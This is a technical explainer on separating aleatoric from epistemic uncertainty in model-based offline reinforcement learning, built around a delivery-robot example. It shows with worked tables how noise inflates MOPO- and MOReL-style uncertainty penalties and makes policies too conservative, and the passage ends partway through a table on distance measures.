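# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in noisy environments, and why uncertainty penalties become too conservative

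## Two kinds of uncertainty and the penalties built on them

A delivery robot choosing between two paths can be uncertain about them for two reasons, called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. One path runs along an exposed embankment. The robot has driven it a thousand times, and on every trip gusts of wind push it sideways by a different amount, never far enough to matter. The other path is sheltered, but the robot has driven only a few metres of it. The uncertainty about the next metre of the embankment is aleatoric because the outcome itself is random, and another thousand such trips would not remove it. A few more trips would shrink the uncertainty about the sheltered path, which is epistemic because it comes from limited knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty is commonly called noise, and noise is heteroscedastic when its size varies from place to place, as it does between these two paths.

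Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the contrast by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put the odds at one half for both questions, but a reference book can settle only the second.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards which actions to take, the two kinds call for different behaviour. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a system that is still free to explore. It has reason to visit regions of high epistemic uncertainty because it can learn from them, but it would learn little from noisy regions, which may also be dangerous. A system that can no longer explore has reason to avoid regions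 of high epistemic uncertainty, because it has no way to learn what it doesn't know about them.

### The split depends on the model

A robot that cannot measure wind has to treat it as noise. With a wind sensor, the robot could predict much of the sideways push, because the apparent randomness came from a missing input. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on risk analysis in engineering, defines the two kinds of uncertainty accordingly. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (the paper's spelling) if the modeller sees none.

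Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with a picture of two overlapping classes. With one measured feature, points in the overlap can't be classified with certainty, however much data is collected. A second feature separates the classes completely. But a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so adding the feature lowers the aleatoric uncertainty and raises the epistemic uncertainty. Similarly, a robot with a new wind sensor has to learn how it drifts at each wind speed, and at first it has data from few trips at any given speed.

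The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty can also depend on timing. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review on the site ICLR Blogposts, applies an argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen about sequential decisions to chatbots that can ask follow-up questions. A chatbot's uncertainty is reducible as long as it can still gather information. Once it stops asking and answers, the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric until it finds another question to ask. The review also describes a dispute over models that are too simple for their task. Some researchers count the resulting error as aleatoric because more data will not remove it, while Hüllermeier and Waegeman count it as epistemic because a better class of model would.

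The distinction is still useful despite these disputes, but a claim about "the noise" is incomplete unless we specify which inputs the model receives. When a robot learns from a fixed log of past trips, the log largely determines those inputs. If nobody recorded the wind, the wind is noise for every model fitted to that log, even if the next robot carries a wind sensor.

### Measuring both kinds with an ensemble

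The robot uses a dynamics model, a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) describes the usual design. A neural network takes the state and action and, for each quantity it predicts, outputs a mean μ (its best guess) and a variance σ² (the size of the scatter around that guess). The part of the network that produces σ² is the variance head. Training adjusts both outputs to make the transitions in the data as probable as possible under the predicted bell curve.

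A single network of this kind gives one number for the spread, and Benechehab and colleagues note that in a noisy environment this number reflects both kinds of uncertainty. The standard remedy is to train an ensemble of networks on the same task, each from a different random starting point and on a different random resample of the data. The members' means tend to be similar where data are plentiful, but they diverge where data are too scarce to constrain them. The spread of the means, known as disagreement, is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and the members' own variances are used to estimate noise.

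The law of total variance ties the two together:

total variance = average predicted variance + variance of the predicted means

For K members, the total variance is (1/K) Σ σₖ² plus (1/K) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)², where μ̄ is the average of the means. Benechehab and colleagues list its square root, the standard deviation of an equal mixture of the members, as one of the uncertainty measures in use. Suppose three members predict how far the robot will drift sideways, in centimetres, over the next stretch of each path.

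| | Embankment | Sheltered path |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 10, 10, 13 | −6, 0, 6 |
| Predicted variances | 34, 36, 38 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
| Average predicted variance (noise) | 36 | 1 |
| Variance of the means (disagreement) | 2 | 24 |
| Total variance | 38 | 25 |

By total variance the embankment is the more uncertain path. By disagreement the sheltered path is, by a factor of twelve.

The total uncertainty alone does not show how much is noise and how much is ignorance. For example, if a coin is certainly fair, and heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of a toss is 1/4, all of it noise. If nothing is known about the coin, so that every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the variance is still 1/4, but 1/6 is noise and 1/12 is ignorance about the coin's bias. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use these two coins to show that averaging over the possible models hides epistemic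 uncertainty, since the predicted probability of heads is one half in both cases.

Variance is one of several measures of uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) derives the measure from the loss used to score predictions. If the loss is squared error, the best prediction is the mean and its expected loss is the variance. If the system must predict probabilities and is scored by logarithmic loss, the same reasoning leads to entropy. The epistemic part is then the mutual information, which is how much one more observation is expected to reveal about the model. The formulas also vary in ways that affect whether the parts can be added. Charpentier and colleagues, for instance, average σ, whereas the law of total variance uses σ², so their aleatoric and epistemic estimates do not sum to the total variance.

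Bickford Smith and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. People want the split to separate the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited further data from the uncertainty that such data would remove. The average over the current members, labelled "noise" in the table, only estimates the first, and the remainder, labelled "disagreement", only estimates the second. Both estimates can be far off, even though the law of total variance holds exactly for the ensemble's own outputs. For example, three members that share the same mistake show no disagreement, and a variance head trained on few examples can misestimate the noise.

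### Why a policy learned from fixed data needs caution

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset to learn a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) without further trials in the environment. It suits settings such as healthcare and driving, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. Model-based methods first fit a dynamics model to the dataset, then train the policy on trajectories simulated by that model.

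The problem arises because policy training searches for whatever earns the highest predicted reward. Where data are sparse, the model underestimates some unexplored routes and overestimates others, and the search favors the overestimated ones. If ten unexplored shortcuts are each truly worth 5 points, and the model's estimates are independently off by typically 3 points in either direction, the best-looking shortcut will appear to be worth about 9.6 points on average. This happens even when the model is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate introduces a bias.

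The established name for this is model exploitation, which Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) use in *MOReL*. They cite an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that planning in a model fitted to offline data, with no safeguard, can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one. A robot that was still exploring would drive down the overrated shortcut, meet the ditch and add the ditch to its data. Offline, no new data arrive to correct the mistake, as Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) stress in *MOPO*.

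Noise alone does not create an error for the search to exploit. If the model has the correct distribution of gusts, its average over them is also correct. This is why caution in offline learning is, in principle, aimed at epistemic uncertainty.

How much caution a task needs has to be determined by experiment. Yu and colleagues ran a model-based method with no penalty on two offline tasks and found that it did much better than a standard model-free method, so a learned model can be useful even without a safeguard against exploitation. They report that adding the penalty brought a further substantial gain.

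### The soft penalty and the hard threshold

The soft penalty subtracts an amount from the reward in proportion to estimated uncertainty:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, u(s, a) is the uncertainty estimate for that state and action, and the penalty weight λ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of uncertainty. Any ordinary learning algorithm can then train a policy on the penalised reward. The policy may still enter uncertain regions if the expected reward outweighs the penalty.

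Yu and colleagues justify the formula by bounding the gap between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality. This gap is a sum of one-step errors, each measuring how far the model misjudges the value of the next state. Each error is at most a constant c times the distance between the model's distribution over next states and the true one. So if u is at least as large as that distance everywhere, and λ equals c times the discount factor γ (the rate at which future rewards lose weight), a policy's real return is at least as high as its penalised return in the model.

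The guarantee is strict, and its constants are large. With rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, c is 1/(1 − γ) = 100 and λ is 99. A distance of only 0.05 then subtracts almost 5 from a reward that is at most 1.

In this argument, u stands for the model's error. If a model had learned the embankment's gusts perfectly, its distribution over next states would match the real one. The distance between the two distributions would be zero, and so would the theoretical penalty, however hard the wind blew. But nobody can compute that distance without knowing the true dynamics, so Yu and colleagues substitute an estimate based on the model's predicted variance.

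The other form of caution is a hard threshold on estimated uncertainty, above which a state or action counts as unknown. Kidambi and colleagues classify a state-action pair as known if the model's distribution over next states is guaranteed to lie within a distance α of the true one, and as unknown otherwise. Known pairs keep their full reward, while unknown pairs lead directly to an artificial state named HALT, which has no exit and gives a reward of −κ at every step. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the soft penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, which HALT prevents.

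The test for "known" requires a guarantee, and Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge that a state where the model is accurate can still count as unknown because its accuracy can't be guaranteed. As the dataset grows, the other sources of loss in their bound shrink away, apart from any shortfall in the planning itself, and the term that remains depends on how soon the best policy would reach an unknown pair. That term is zero if the policy would never reach one, but if it would reach one at the first step, the bound allows a loss as large as the whole range of possible returns. A detector that still flags the embankment after the thousandth trip, because the drift still varies, would keep that term large no matter how much data came in.

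Researchers can easily miss this problem in their usual tests. Most work on offline reinforcement learning uses the simulated locomotion tasks in the D4RL benchmark collection, and Benechehab and colleagues point out that these environments are deterministic. All of the model's error there is therefore epistemic, and there is no environmental noise to penalize by mistake. On the embankment, there is. Both forms of caution are based on the model's error in theory, but on some measure of spread in practice. When the environment is itself random, the question for each is how much of the noise enters the estimate and how many good, well-explored options the policy avoids as a result.

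## How noise raises an uncertainty estimate

Some uncertainty estimates rise with noise because their formula includes it. Others rise because noisy observations provide less information, so the model is less accurate where the environment is more random. A penalty meant for model error works as intended only in the second case. Noise also affects how the networks train, how far simulated trajectories spread, and how accurately a small ensemble can estimate uncertainty.

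### Total spread includes the noise

The total variance can never fall below the noise variance, which is one of its two terms. If further trips reduced the disagreement on the embankment from 2 to zero, the total would still be 36, above the sheltered path's 25. Noise also limits how small the prediction error, the gap between the predicted and the observed next state, can get. Even a perfect model of the embankment would be off by about 6 centimetres in the robot's position on a typical trip.

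*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) studies this problem in exploration, where a system earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states. In a random environment, a bonus based on prediction error may never fade, so the system can keep returning to states whose dynamics its model has already learned. An uncertainty penalty is such a bonus with a minus sign, so the same flaw will make a cautious system avoid those states.

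The demonstration used a simple regression task and an ensemble of networks with variance heads. When the noise was equal everywhere, the entropy of the prediction (a measure of its total spread) and the mutual information were high in mostly the same places. When the middle of the range had extra noise, the entropy peaked there even though the model had ample data, but the mutual information stayed low.

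Equal noise does less harm because it adds the same amount to every state's total variance and leaves the order of the states unchanged. It still shrinks the differences between states when the estimate is a standard deviation. Two states with disagreement variances of 1 and 9 have standard deviations of 1 and 3. Adding noise of 36 to both variances raises the standard deviations to 6.1 and 6.7, so the second is only 10% larger than the first instead of three times as large. Heteroscedastic noise can reverse the order, as it does for the embankment and the sheltered path.

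The total variance correctly describes how far the next state may land from the prediction. Using it to measure what the model has yet to learn is a mistake that more data will not correct.

### Noise slows learning

Dropping the noise term from the estimate removes only part of the influence of noise. The average of n independent observations with noise of standard deviation σ has a standard error of σ/√n, so a region with ten times the noise needs a hundred times the data for the same accuracy. If σ is 6 centimetres on the embankment, the average drift over a thousand trips has a standard error of about 0.19 centimetres. On a calm path where σ is 0.6 centimetres, ten trips give the same standard error.

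The same relation appears in methods that use four parameters to predict a mean, a noise level and the uncertainty about both. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) gives the expected noise variance for this design as β/(α − 1) and the epistemic variance as β/(ν(α − 1)). The epistemic variance is therefore the expected noise variance divided by ν, which acts like a number of observations.

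An uncertainty estimate can change greatly with the choice of measure, as a comparison of three regions shows. Region A is quiet and well explored, B is noisy and equally well explored, and C is quiet but has a single observation. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the noise level σ is known and that every value of the mean was equally plausible before any data were collected (a flat prior).

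| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Observations, n | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Total spread, σ√(1 + 1/n) | 0.1005 | 1.005 | 0.141 |
| Epistemic standard deviation, σ/√n | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mutual information, ½ ln(1 + 1/n), in nats | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.347 |

The mutual information is the entropy of the whole prediction minus the entropy of the noise alone. For bell curves this difference is the logarithm of the total spread divided by σ, so σ cancels and only n remains. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.)

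Total spread is by far the highest for B, followed by C and then A. The epistemic standard deviation is the same for B and C, and ten times as high as for A. Mutual information is by far the highest for C and is the same for A and B.

The last two measures differ over B because one measures how uncertain the model's mean is, and the other measures how much the next observation would reduce that uncertainty. The mean is as uncertain in B as in C, but reducing the uncertainty takes many more observations in B. One more observation in C would cut the epistemic standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.071, while one more in B would cut it only to 0.0995. A low mutual information therefore shows that the next observation would reduce the uncertainty only slightly, and the mean may still be inaccurate.

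Whether B or C deserves the larger penalty depends on what counts as model error. Suppose the predicted mean is off by one epistemic standard deviation in each region. If a position error of 0.1 matters equally everywhere, B and C are equally bad. But the bound behind the soft penalty depends on how much the predicted and real distributions over next states differ. One measure of this is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the predicted bell curve into the real one. That share is about 4% in A and B and 38% in C, because an error of 0.1 is a tenth of the width of B's curve but the full width of C's.

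On either view, the higher epistemic standard deviation in B is a real lack of knowledge, and an estimator that reports it is working correctly. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) measured the strength of this effect in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outputs from a known random process with known noise, which let them compute the true epistemic uncertainty given the data. Across their tasks, the true noise and the true posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42, so even a flawless estimator would have rated noisy points as more uncertain, on average. The figure depends on the noise patterns and data coverage they chose, so it can't be assumed to hold for a robot's log.

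An ensemble reproduces the σ/√n effect only if its members train on different samples of the noise. When each member trains on its own random resample of the n observations, the resample averages vary by about σ/√n, and the members' means vary with them. When all members train on the same data, they share the same noise, so any disagreement must have another source. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) derives a formula for the disagreement in such an ensemble when every member fits the training data exactly. The formula depends on the scale of the random starting weights and the point at which the members make their predictions, and it includes neither the noise nor the true epistemic uncertainty.

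In one experiment, noise hardly raised the epistemic estimate. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) randomly changed the class labels of between 1% and 75% of the examples in a small classification task. The epistemic estimate of a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) rose slightly, and that of an ensemble of neural networks stayed very low, although its members trained on different resamples. This is consistent with the σ/√n argument, because the experiment measured epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, which does not depend on σ in the three-region example.

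### Misfit recorded as noise

A variance head learns from the gaps between predictions and outcomes, and those gaps look the same whether a gust caused them or a mistake in the predicted mean. For an observed outcome y, a predicted mean μ and a predicted variance σ², standard training minimises

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term penalizes a large error less when the predicted variance is also large, and the first term keeps the variance from growing without limit. If the mean stays fixed, the best value of σ² is the average squared error, which equals the true noise variance plus the square of the misfit in the mean. Training moves the mean towards the data in proportion to (y − μ)/σ², so a high predicted variance weakens the correction.

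Suppose that early in training the predicted mean is off by 0.5 in both A and B. The predicted variance settles at 0.26 in A and 1.25 in B, and the average pull on the mean is 1.9 in A and 0.4 in B. When the error has fallen to 0.1 in both regions, the pull is 5 in A and 0.1 in B, so B gets a fiftieth of the correction that A gets for the same error.

This weighting is sensible where the noise is real, since a noisy observation carries less information about the mean. But it also down-weights regions that are merely hard to fit. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) described the resulting feedback loop in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. When the network cannot yet fit a region, its large errors there raise the predicted variance, which then reduces that region's weight in further training.

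The paper's example is a sine curve of height 0.4 with noise of only 0.01. A network trained on squared error alone reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. A network trained with the loss above still had not fitted part of the curve after ten million updates, and it predicted a large variance there. The loss has the same effect as sampling the badly fitted points less and less often. By the end, their effective chance of selection had fallen to about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under even sampling.

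Seitzer and colleagues found the same pattern in data for a dynamics model, where training had in effect stopped fitting a fraction of the points by assigning them high uncertainty. These points were the most important to model correctly because they recorded physical interactions. The equivalent on the embankment would be a model that treats a loose kerbstone, which always knocks the robot the same way, as a stretch of strong gusts.

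*Position* (2025), which argues that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, uses synthetic data with almost no noise to test an ensemble whose members share such a misfit. The ensemble's noise estimate was far too high because it included the bias in the predicted means, while disagreement between members remained low. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same effect in models that are too simple for their task, and claims that it disappears once the models are expressive enough. The sine curve example shows that expressiveness is not enough, since the network could represent the curve but training still failed to find it.

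Wizgall and colleagues correctly count misfit as part of epistemic uncertainty. Under squared error, they define epistemic uncertainty as the spread of the functions that remain plausible given the data, plus the squared distance between the model's prediction and the average of those functions. They call the second part the deployment gap. Disagreement can at best estimate the first part.

The high predicted variance in such a region is therefore epistemic uncertainty mislabelled as aleatoric. Discarding the variance heads' output to stop penalising gusts also discards the evidence of the shared misfit.

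One of several proposed remedies, from Seitzer and colleagues, is to multiply each point's loss by σ^(2β), which training treats as a constant. The pull on the mean then becomes (y − μ)/σ^(2 − 2β). Setting β to 0 gives the original loss, and setting it to 1 removes the variance from the pull. At their recommended value of 0.5, test error fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064 for a dynamics model of a sliding object, and from 0.00163 to 0.00096 for a model of a robot arm picking up objects.

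Van Katwyk and Bergen (2025), in *HybridFlow*, still consider this loss unstable and train the noise model first, separately from the model that makes the predictions. *CAAL* (2026) lists other approaches, such as replacing the bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution or preventing the variance part of the loss from changing the mean. Another option is to rewrite the loss in natural parameters, so that the plain prediction error drives updates to the mean. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) suggests that this may help only where the noise varies across the data, and Wizgall and colleagues found that for some methods it made the two uncertainty estimates more closely related. The problem remains open, and *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same weakening of the pull on the mean and again proposes training the two outputs separately.

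Large networks can also underestimate the variance. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) describes networks with enough capacity to fit every training point exactly, including the noise. The errors on the training data then vanish, and training drives the predicted variance towards zero. The paper recommends fitting the variance afterwards, on data not used to fit the mean. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) instead trains the mean and variance together and adds constraints on both.

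The noise that disappears from the variance heads in this way can reappear as disagreement between ensemble members. If the members have memorised different resamples, their means differ by whatever noise each has memorised. The means are inaccurate in that case, but overfitting causes the inaccuracy, and a better training procedure could remove much of it without new data.

### Simulated trajectories drift apart

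Trajectory sampling is the common way to simulate several steps. The program picks an ensemble member, draws the next state at random from that member's predicted bell curve, and feeds that state into the next prediction. Each trajectory therefore has its own sequence of simulated gusts.

Noise can make the members of an ensemble appear to disagree even when they are identical and perfect. With noise of 6 centimetres per stretch and nothing to steer the robot back, the simulated positions have a standard deviation of 6 × √9 = 18 centimetres after nine stretches. If each member then predicts the mean of the tenth position from its own trajectory, those means also have a standard deviation of 18 centimetres. Treating this spread as disagreement gives a variance of 324 square centimetres, when the true disagreement is zero. If the robot steers so that only half of any deviation remains at the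 next stretch, this false disagreement levels off at a standard deviation of about 3.5 centimetres.

This rise is purely an estimation error, because it comes from comparing the members on different inputs. In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) avoid it by carrying mean predictions forward alongside the random trajectories and measuring disagreement on the mean predictions. A penalty computed one step at a time also avoids it if all members predict from the same simulated state and action.

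The one-step version has an advantage over following the means because it can capture genuine rises in epistemic uncertainty caused by noise. A gust may carry the robot off its usual line and onto ground where the log has few data, and the members then disagree because the data are sparse. A trajectory made only of mean predictions might never reach that ground.

Trajectory sampling also makes ignorance look like noise. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that choosing an ensemble member at random adds the differences between members to the randomness of the environment, so the simulated states spread more widely than real ones would. Each step starts from the inflated spread of the one before. On the sheltered path, the simulated variance per stretch is 25, of which only 1 is noise. After ten stretches with a fresh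 choice of member at each, and no steering, the simulated positions have a standard deviation of about 16 centimetres, whereas noise alone would give about 3. A measure of total spread would give the larger figure. The excess comes from real ignorance about the path, but in simulation it affects the policy in the same way as wind.

Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained a model with five prediction heads on simulated data from ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, and recorded how the heads' disagreement grew with forecast length. At the end of a warm-up phase, the typical disagreement was 0.081 at the second step, 0.106 at the fourth, 0.122 at the sixth and 0.133 at the eighth, an increase of about 65%. The heads' own errors also accumulate with each step, so the growth cannot be attributed to noise alone.

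### Small ensembles and unknown noise levels

If an ensemble's members produce random outcomes instead of predicted means, someone has to estimate each mean from a few samples, and the sampling error then looks like disagreement. Climate models work this way, since every run is one possible history of the weather. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) compares a handful of models with five runs each and gives the expected value of the measured disagreement:

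true disagreement + noise variance / n

Here n is the number of runs per model. With five samples per member, the measured disagreement on the embankment would be 2 + 36/5 = 9.2 on average, more than four times its true value. On the sheltered path it would be 24.2 instead of 24. Subtracting the second term corrects this estimation error. In the climate comparison, the correction lowered the estimated disagreement between models but left the main conclusions unchanged. Networks with a separate output for the mean avoid the problem, as long as the disagreement is computed from that output and not from sampled states.

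*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that the estimated variance is less stable when the ensemble is small. If the members' means are normally distributed around the truth, the measured disagreement among five members will exceed twice its own average about 9% of the time by chance alone. These swings are proportional to the true disagreement, which at equal n is larger where the noise is larger, so the largest overestimates in absolute terms come from noisy regions.

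An ensemble with too few members may also fail to separate the two estimates fully. *Bayesian optimized deep ensemble for uncertainty quantification of deep neural networks* (2024) describes an ensemble trained on simulations of a nuclear reactor's coolant, to which the researchers had added known noise. The ensemble attributed most of the noise to the aleatoric part, but some of the noise's finer spatial detail appeared in the epistemic part. The researchers suggest that more members could improve the separation.

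So far the noise level has been known or well estimated. When it is itself in doubt, the doubt raises the noise estimate. A common approach models the logarithm of the noise variance, because a variance cannot be negative. *Observation-Specific Uncertainty Modeling for Latent-Variable Regression in High-Dimensional Analytical Data* (2026) uses this approach and computes the expected noise as

exp(average log-variance + ½ × variance of the log-variance)

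If the uncertainty in the log-variance has a standard deviation of 1, the expected noise variance is 1.65 times what it would be if the log-variance were known exactly. With a standard deviation of 2, it is more than 7 times as high.

The effect shrinks as data accumulates. For normally distributed noise of unknown variance and a standard uninformative prior, the expected noise variance after n observations is the sample variance times (n − 1)/(n − 3). This is twice the sample variance at n = 5 and 2% above it at n = 100. The epistemic variance of the mean is the expected noise variance divided by n, so it rises by the same factor. The increase correctly reflects a lack of knowledge, but more data can reduce the part added to the noise estimate, even though noise is by definition irreducible.

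Vlastelica and colleagues treat uncertainty about the noise level as epistemic. Their estimate adds the variance of the ensemble members' predicted variances to the variance of their predicted means. This is reasonable in principle, but the added term is very sensitive to noise. With equal data, the typical error in an estimated variance is proportional to the variance itself, so multiplying the noise's standard deviation by ten multiplies the added term by ten thousand.

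The sum also mixes units, because one term is a squared length and the other is a length to the fourth power. For the two paths in the earlier table, measured in centimetres, the sum is 4.7 for the embankment and 24.2 for the sheltered path. In millimetres, the same predictions give about 26,900 for the embankment and 4,100 for the sheltered path, so the embankment now appears less well understood. Rescaling all quantities to a common range before training removes the dependence on units, but the balance between the two terms then depends on the scaling.

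## Why a penalised policy avoids regions that are noisy but safe

Policy training compares actions by their penalised rewards, so an inflated uncertainty estimate does harm only when it changes which action ranks highest. That depends on the penalty formula, the length of the route, and how much better the noisy option really is.

### What three common penalties measure

MOPO, the soft-penalty method of Yu and colleagues, uses the largest standard deviation that any member of the ensemble predicts:

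u(s, a) = maxᵢ σᵢ(s, a)

(If the state has several components, the formula takes the square root of the sum of their squares.) Yu and colleagues wanted an estimate that captures both kinds of uncertainty. They expected the variance heads to recover the noise and the ensemble to reflect the limits of the data, and they used the largest value instead of the average to be more conservative. But the formula leaves out the predicted means, so if the predicted variances stay the same, the penalty does too, however much the ensemble members disagree about where the robot will end up.

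MOReL, the hard-threshold method of Kidambi and colleagues, compares the largest distance between any two members' predicted means with a threshold:

u(s, a) = maxᵢ,ⱼ |μᵢ(s, a) − μⱼ(s, a)|

This formula leaves out the predicted variances, so noise can affect the result only by shifting the means. Kidambi and colleagues gave each member different starting weights and a different order of training examples. They trained all the members on the same dataset, which limits how much noise affects their disagreement.

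The ensemble standard deviation is the square root of the total variance, so it mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) recommended it in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* after comparing it with the penalties of MOPO and MOReL.

The three predictions for the robot's two paths, in centimetres, give the following values.

| Measure | Embankment | Sheltered path |
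|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Largest difference between means (MOReL) | 3 | 12 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 6.2 | 5.0 |

MOPO's penalty is five times as high on the embankment, which the robot has driven a thousand times, as on the sheltered path, which it has little data on. MOReL's measure is four times as high on the path as on the embankment. The ensemble standard deviation reflects the lack of data on the path but is still higher on the embankment.

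### How the penalty changes the choice

The three regions compared earlier show how this affects a decision: A is quiet and well explored, B is noisy and equally well explored, and C is quiet but barely explored. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.6 per step in A and 1.0 in both B and C, the noise pushes the robot around without affecting its reward, and λ is 1. For MOReL's measure, we assume four ensemble members whose means scatter by the epistemic standard deviation, so the largest difference between any two means is about 2.06 times that standard deviation on average.

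| Quantity subtracted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.50 | about 0 | 0.86 |
| Largest difference between means | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Epistemic standard deviation | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Under both penalties that include the noise, C ranks first and B last. The model predicts 1.0 in both regions, but from a hundred observations in B and only one in C. These penalties therefore steer the policy towards the region where the model is most likely to be wrong, which they were meant to prevent. If the policy cannot reach C, it chooses A and earns 0.4 less reward per step than it would in B.

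Collecting more data in B does not remove the penalty. After ten thousand observations, the ensemble standard deviation there is still 1.00 and the penalised reward is still about 0. The epistemic standard deviation falls to 0.01, so penalising only that part would leave a reward of 0.99.

A smaller λ doesn't restore the right order either. When the penalty uses the ensemble standard deviation, B ranks above A only if λ is below 0.44, and at λ = 0.44 C loses just 0.06 of its reward. C ranks above B at every positive λ. When the penalty uses the epistemic standard deviation, B ranks above A until λ reaches 4.4.

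A hard threshold on the ensemble standard deviation has the same problem. If it is low enough to forbid C, it also forbids B, and if it lies between the values for B and C, it forbids only B.

A penalty based on the epistemic standard deviation gives B and C the same score. Subtracting the mutual information instead would leave 0.995 in B and 0.65 in C, but there is no natural way to convert nats of information into units of reward.

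### Small penalties add up over a long route

Yu and colleagues subtract the penalty at every simulated step. Their simulated trajectories last at most five steps, but the penalties add up over more than five because the learning algorithm also estimates the reward after the last step, and it learns that estimate largely from other penalised steps. An unnecessary penalty of 0.1 per step therefore lowers the value of remaining in a noisy region by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

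The length of the route matters most when the reward comes only at the end. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 10 on arrival, the gusts add a penalty of 0.3 on each stretch of the embankment, and waiting at the depot has a return of 0. Ignoring discounting, a route of 20 stretches has a penalised return of 4, so the robot sets off. A route of 40 stretches has a penalised return of −2, so the robot stays at the depot, even though it would arrive and earn the same reward of 10.

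Adding up penalties along a route makes sense when the errors all point in the same direction, because slight overestimates on every stretch add up to a large overestimate for the whole route. Independent gusts, however, partly cancel. Over 50 steps, gusts with a standard deviation of 1 give a total displacement with a standard deviation of about 7, whereas 50 penalties of 1 add up to 50.

Even when a penalty measures only epistemic uncertainty, adding up the standard deviations at each step can overstate the long-run uncertainty. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, derive how epistemic uncertainty about a policy's long-run value accumulates. They assume that the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the others and that the policy never returns to a state. Under these assumptions, the variances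 add up, discounted by γ² per step. If the local standard deviation is 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the long-run standard deviation is about 0.7, while the discounted sum of the standard deviations is about 10. A neural network's errors in neighbouring states tend to be correlated, so the right figure for a real model probably lies between the two.

With a hard threshold, a single flagged step sends the simulated robot to HALT for good. If the gusts have a 1% chance of carrying it onto flagged ground on each stretch, the chance of reaching HALT within 50 stretches is about 40%. Lu and colleagues found that a model's errors tend to come in spikes, after which its predictions along the simulated trajectory can become accurate again. They suggest that penalising the bad steps and letting the trajectory continue may work better than stopping it. They also report that the code Kidambi and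 colleagues released has no HALT state, so the published results may not reflect the full severity of the method as written.

### What the theory charges for noise

In the bound behind MOPO, u has to be at least as large as the distance between the model's distribution over next states and the real one. Yu and colleagues offer more than one way to measure that distance. One is total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, as in the earlier comparison of the three regions. It requires only that rewards have an upper limit. Another is Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move when the moves are as short as possible.

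Wasserstein distance takes the layout of the environment into account, so a small error in position counts as small. But the bound then holds only if there is a limit on how quickly a state's value can change with position. Such a limit would be low on a wide path and very high beside a sheer drop. Yu and colleagues prefer total variation because they consider this condition generally impossible to verify in their setting.

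Suppose a model predicts the standard deviation of the noise, σ, exactly, but its predicted mean is off by δ. The total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions is then 2Φ(δ/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the Wasserstein distance is δ. For δ = 0.1, the values are as follows.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
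| Total variation | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO in practice) | 0.1 | 1 |

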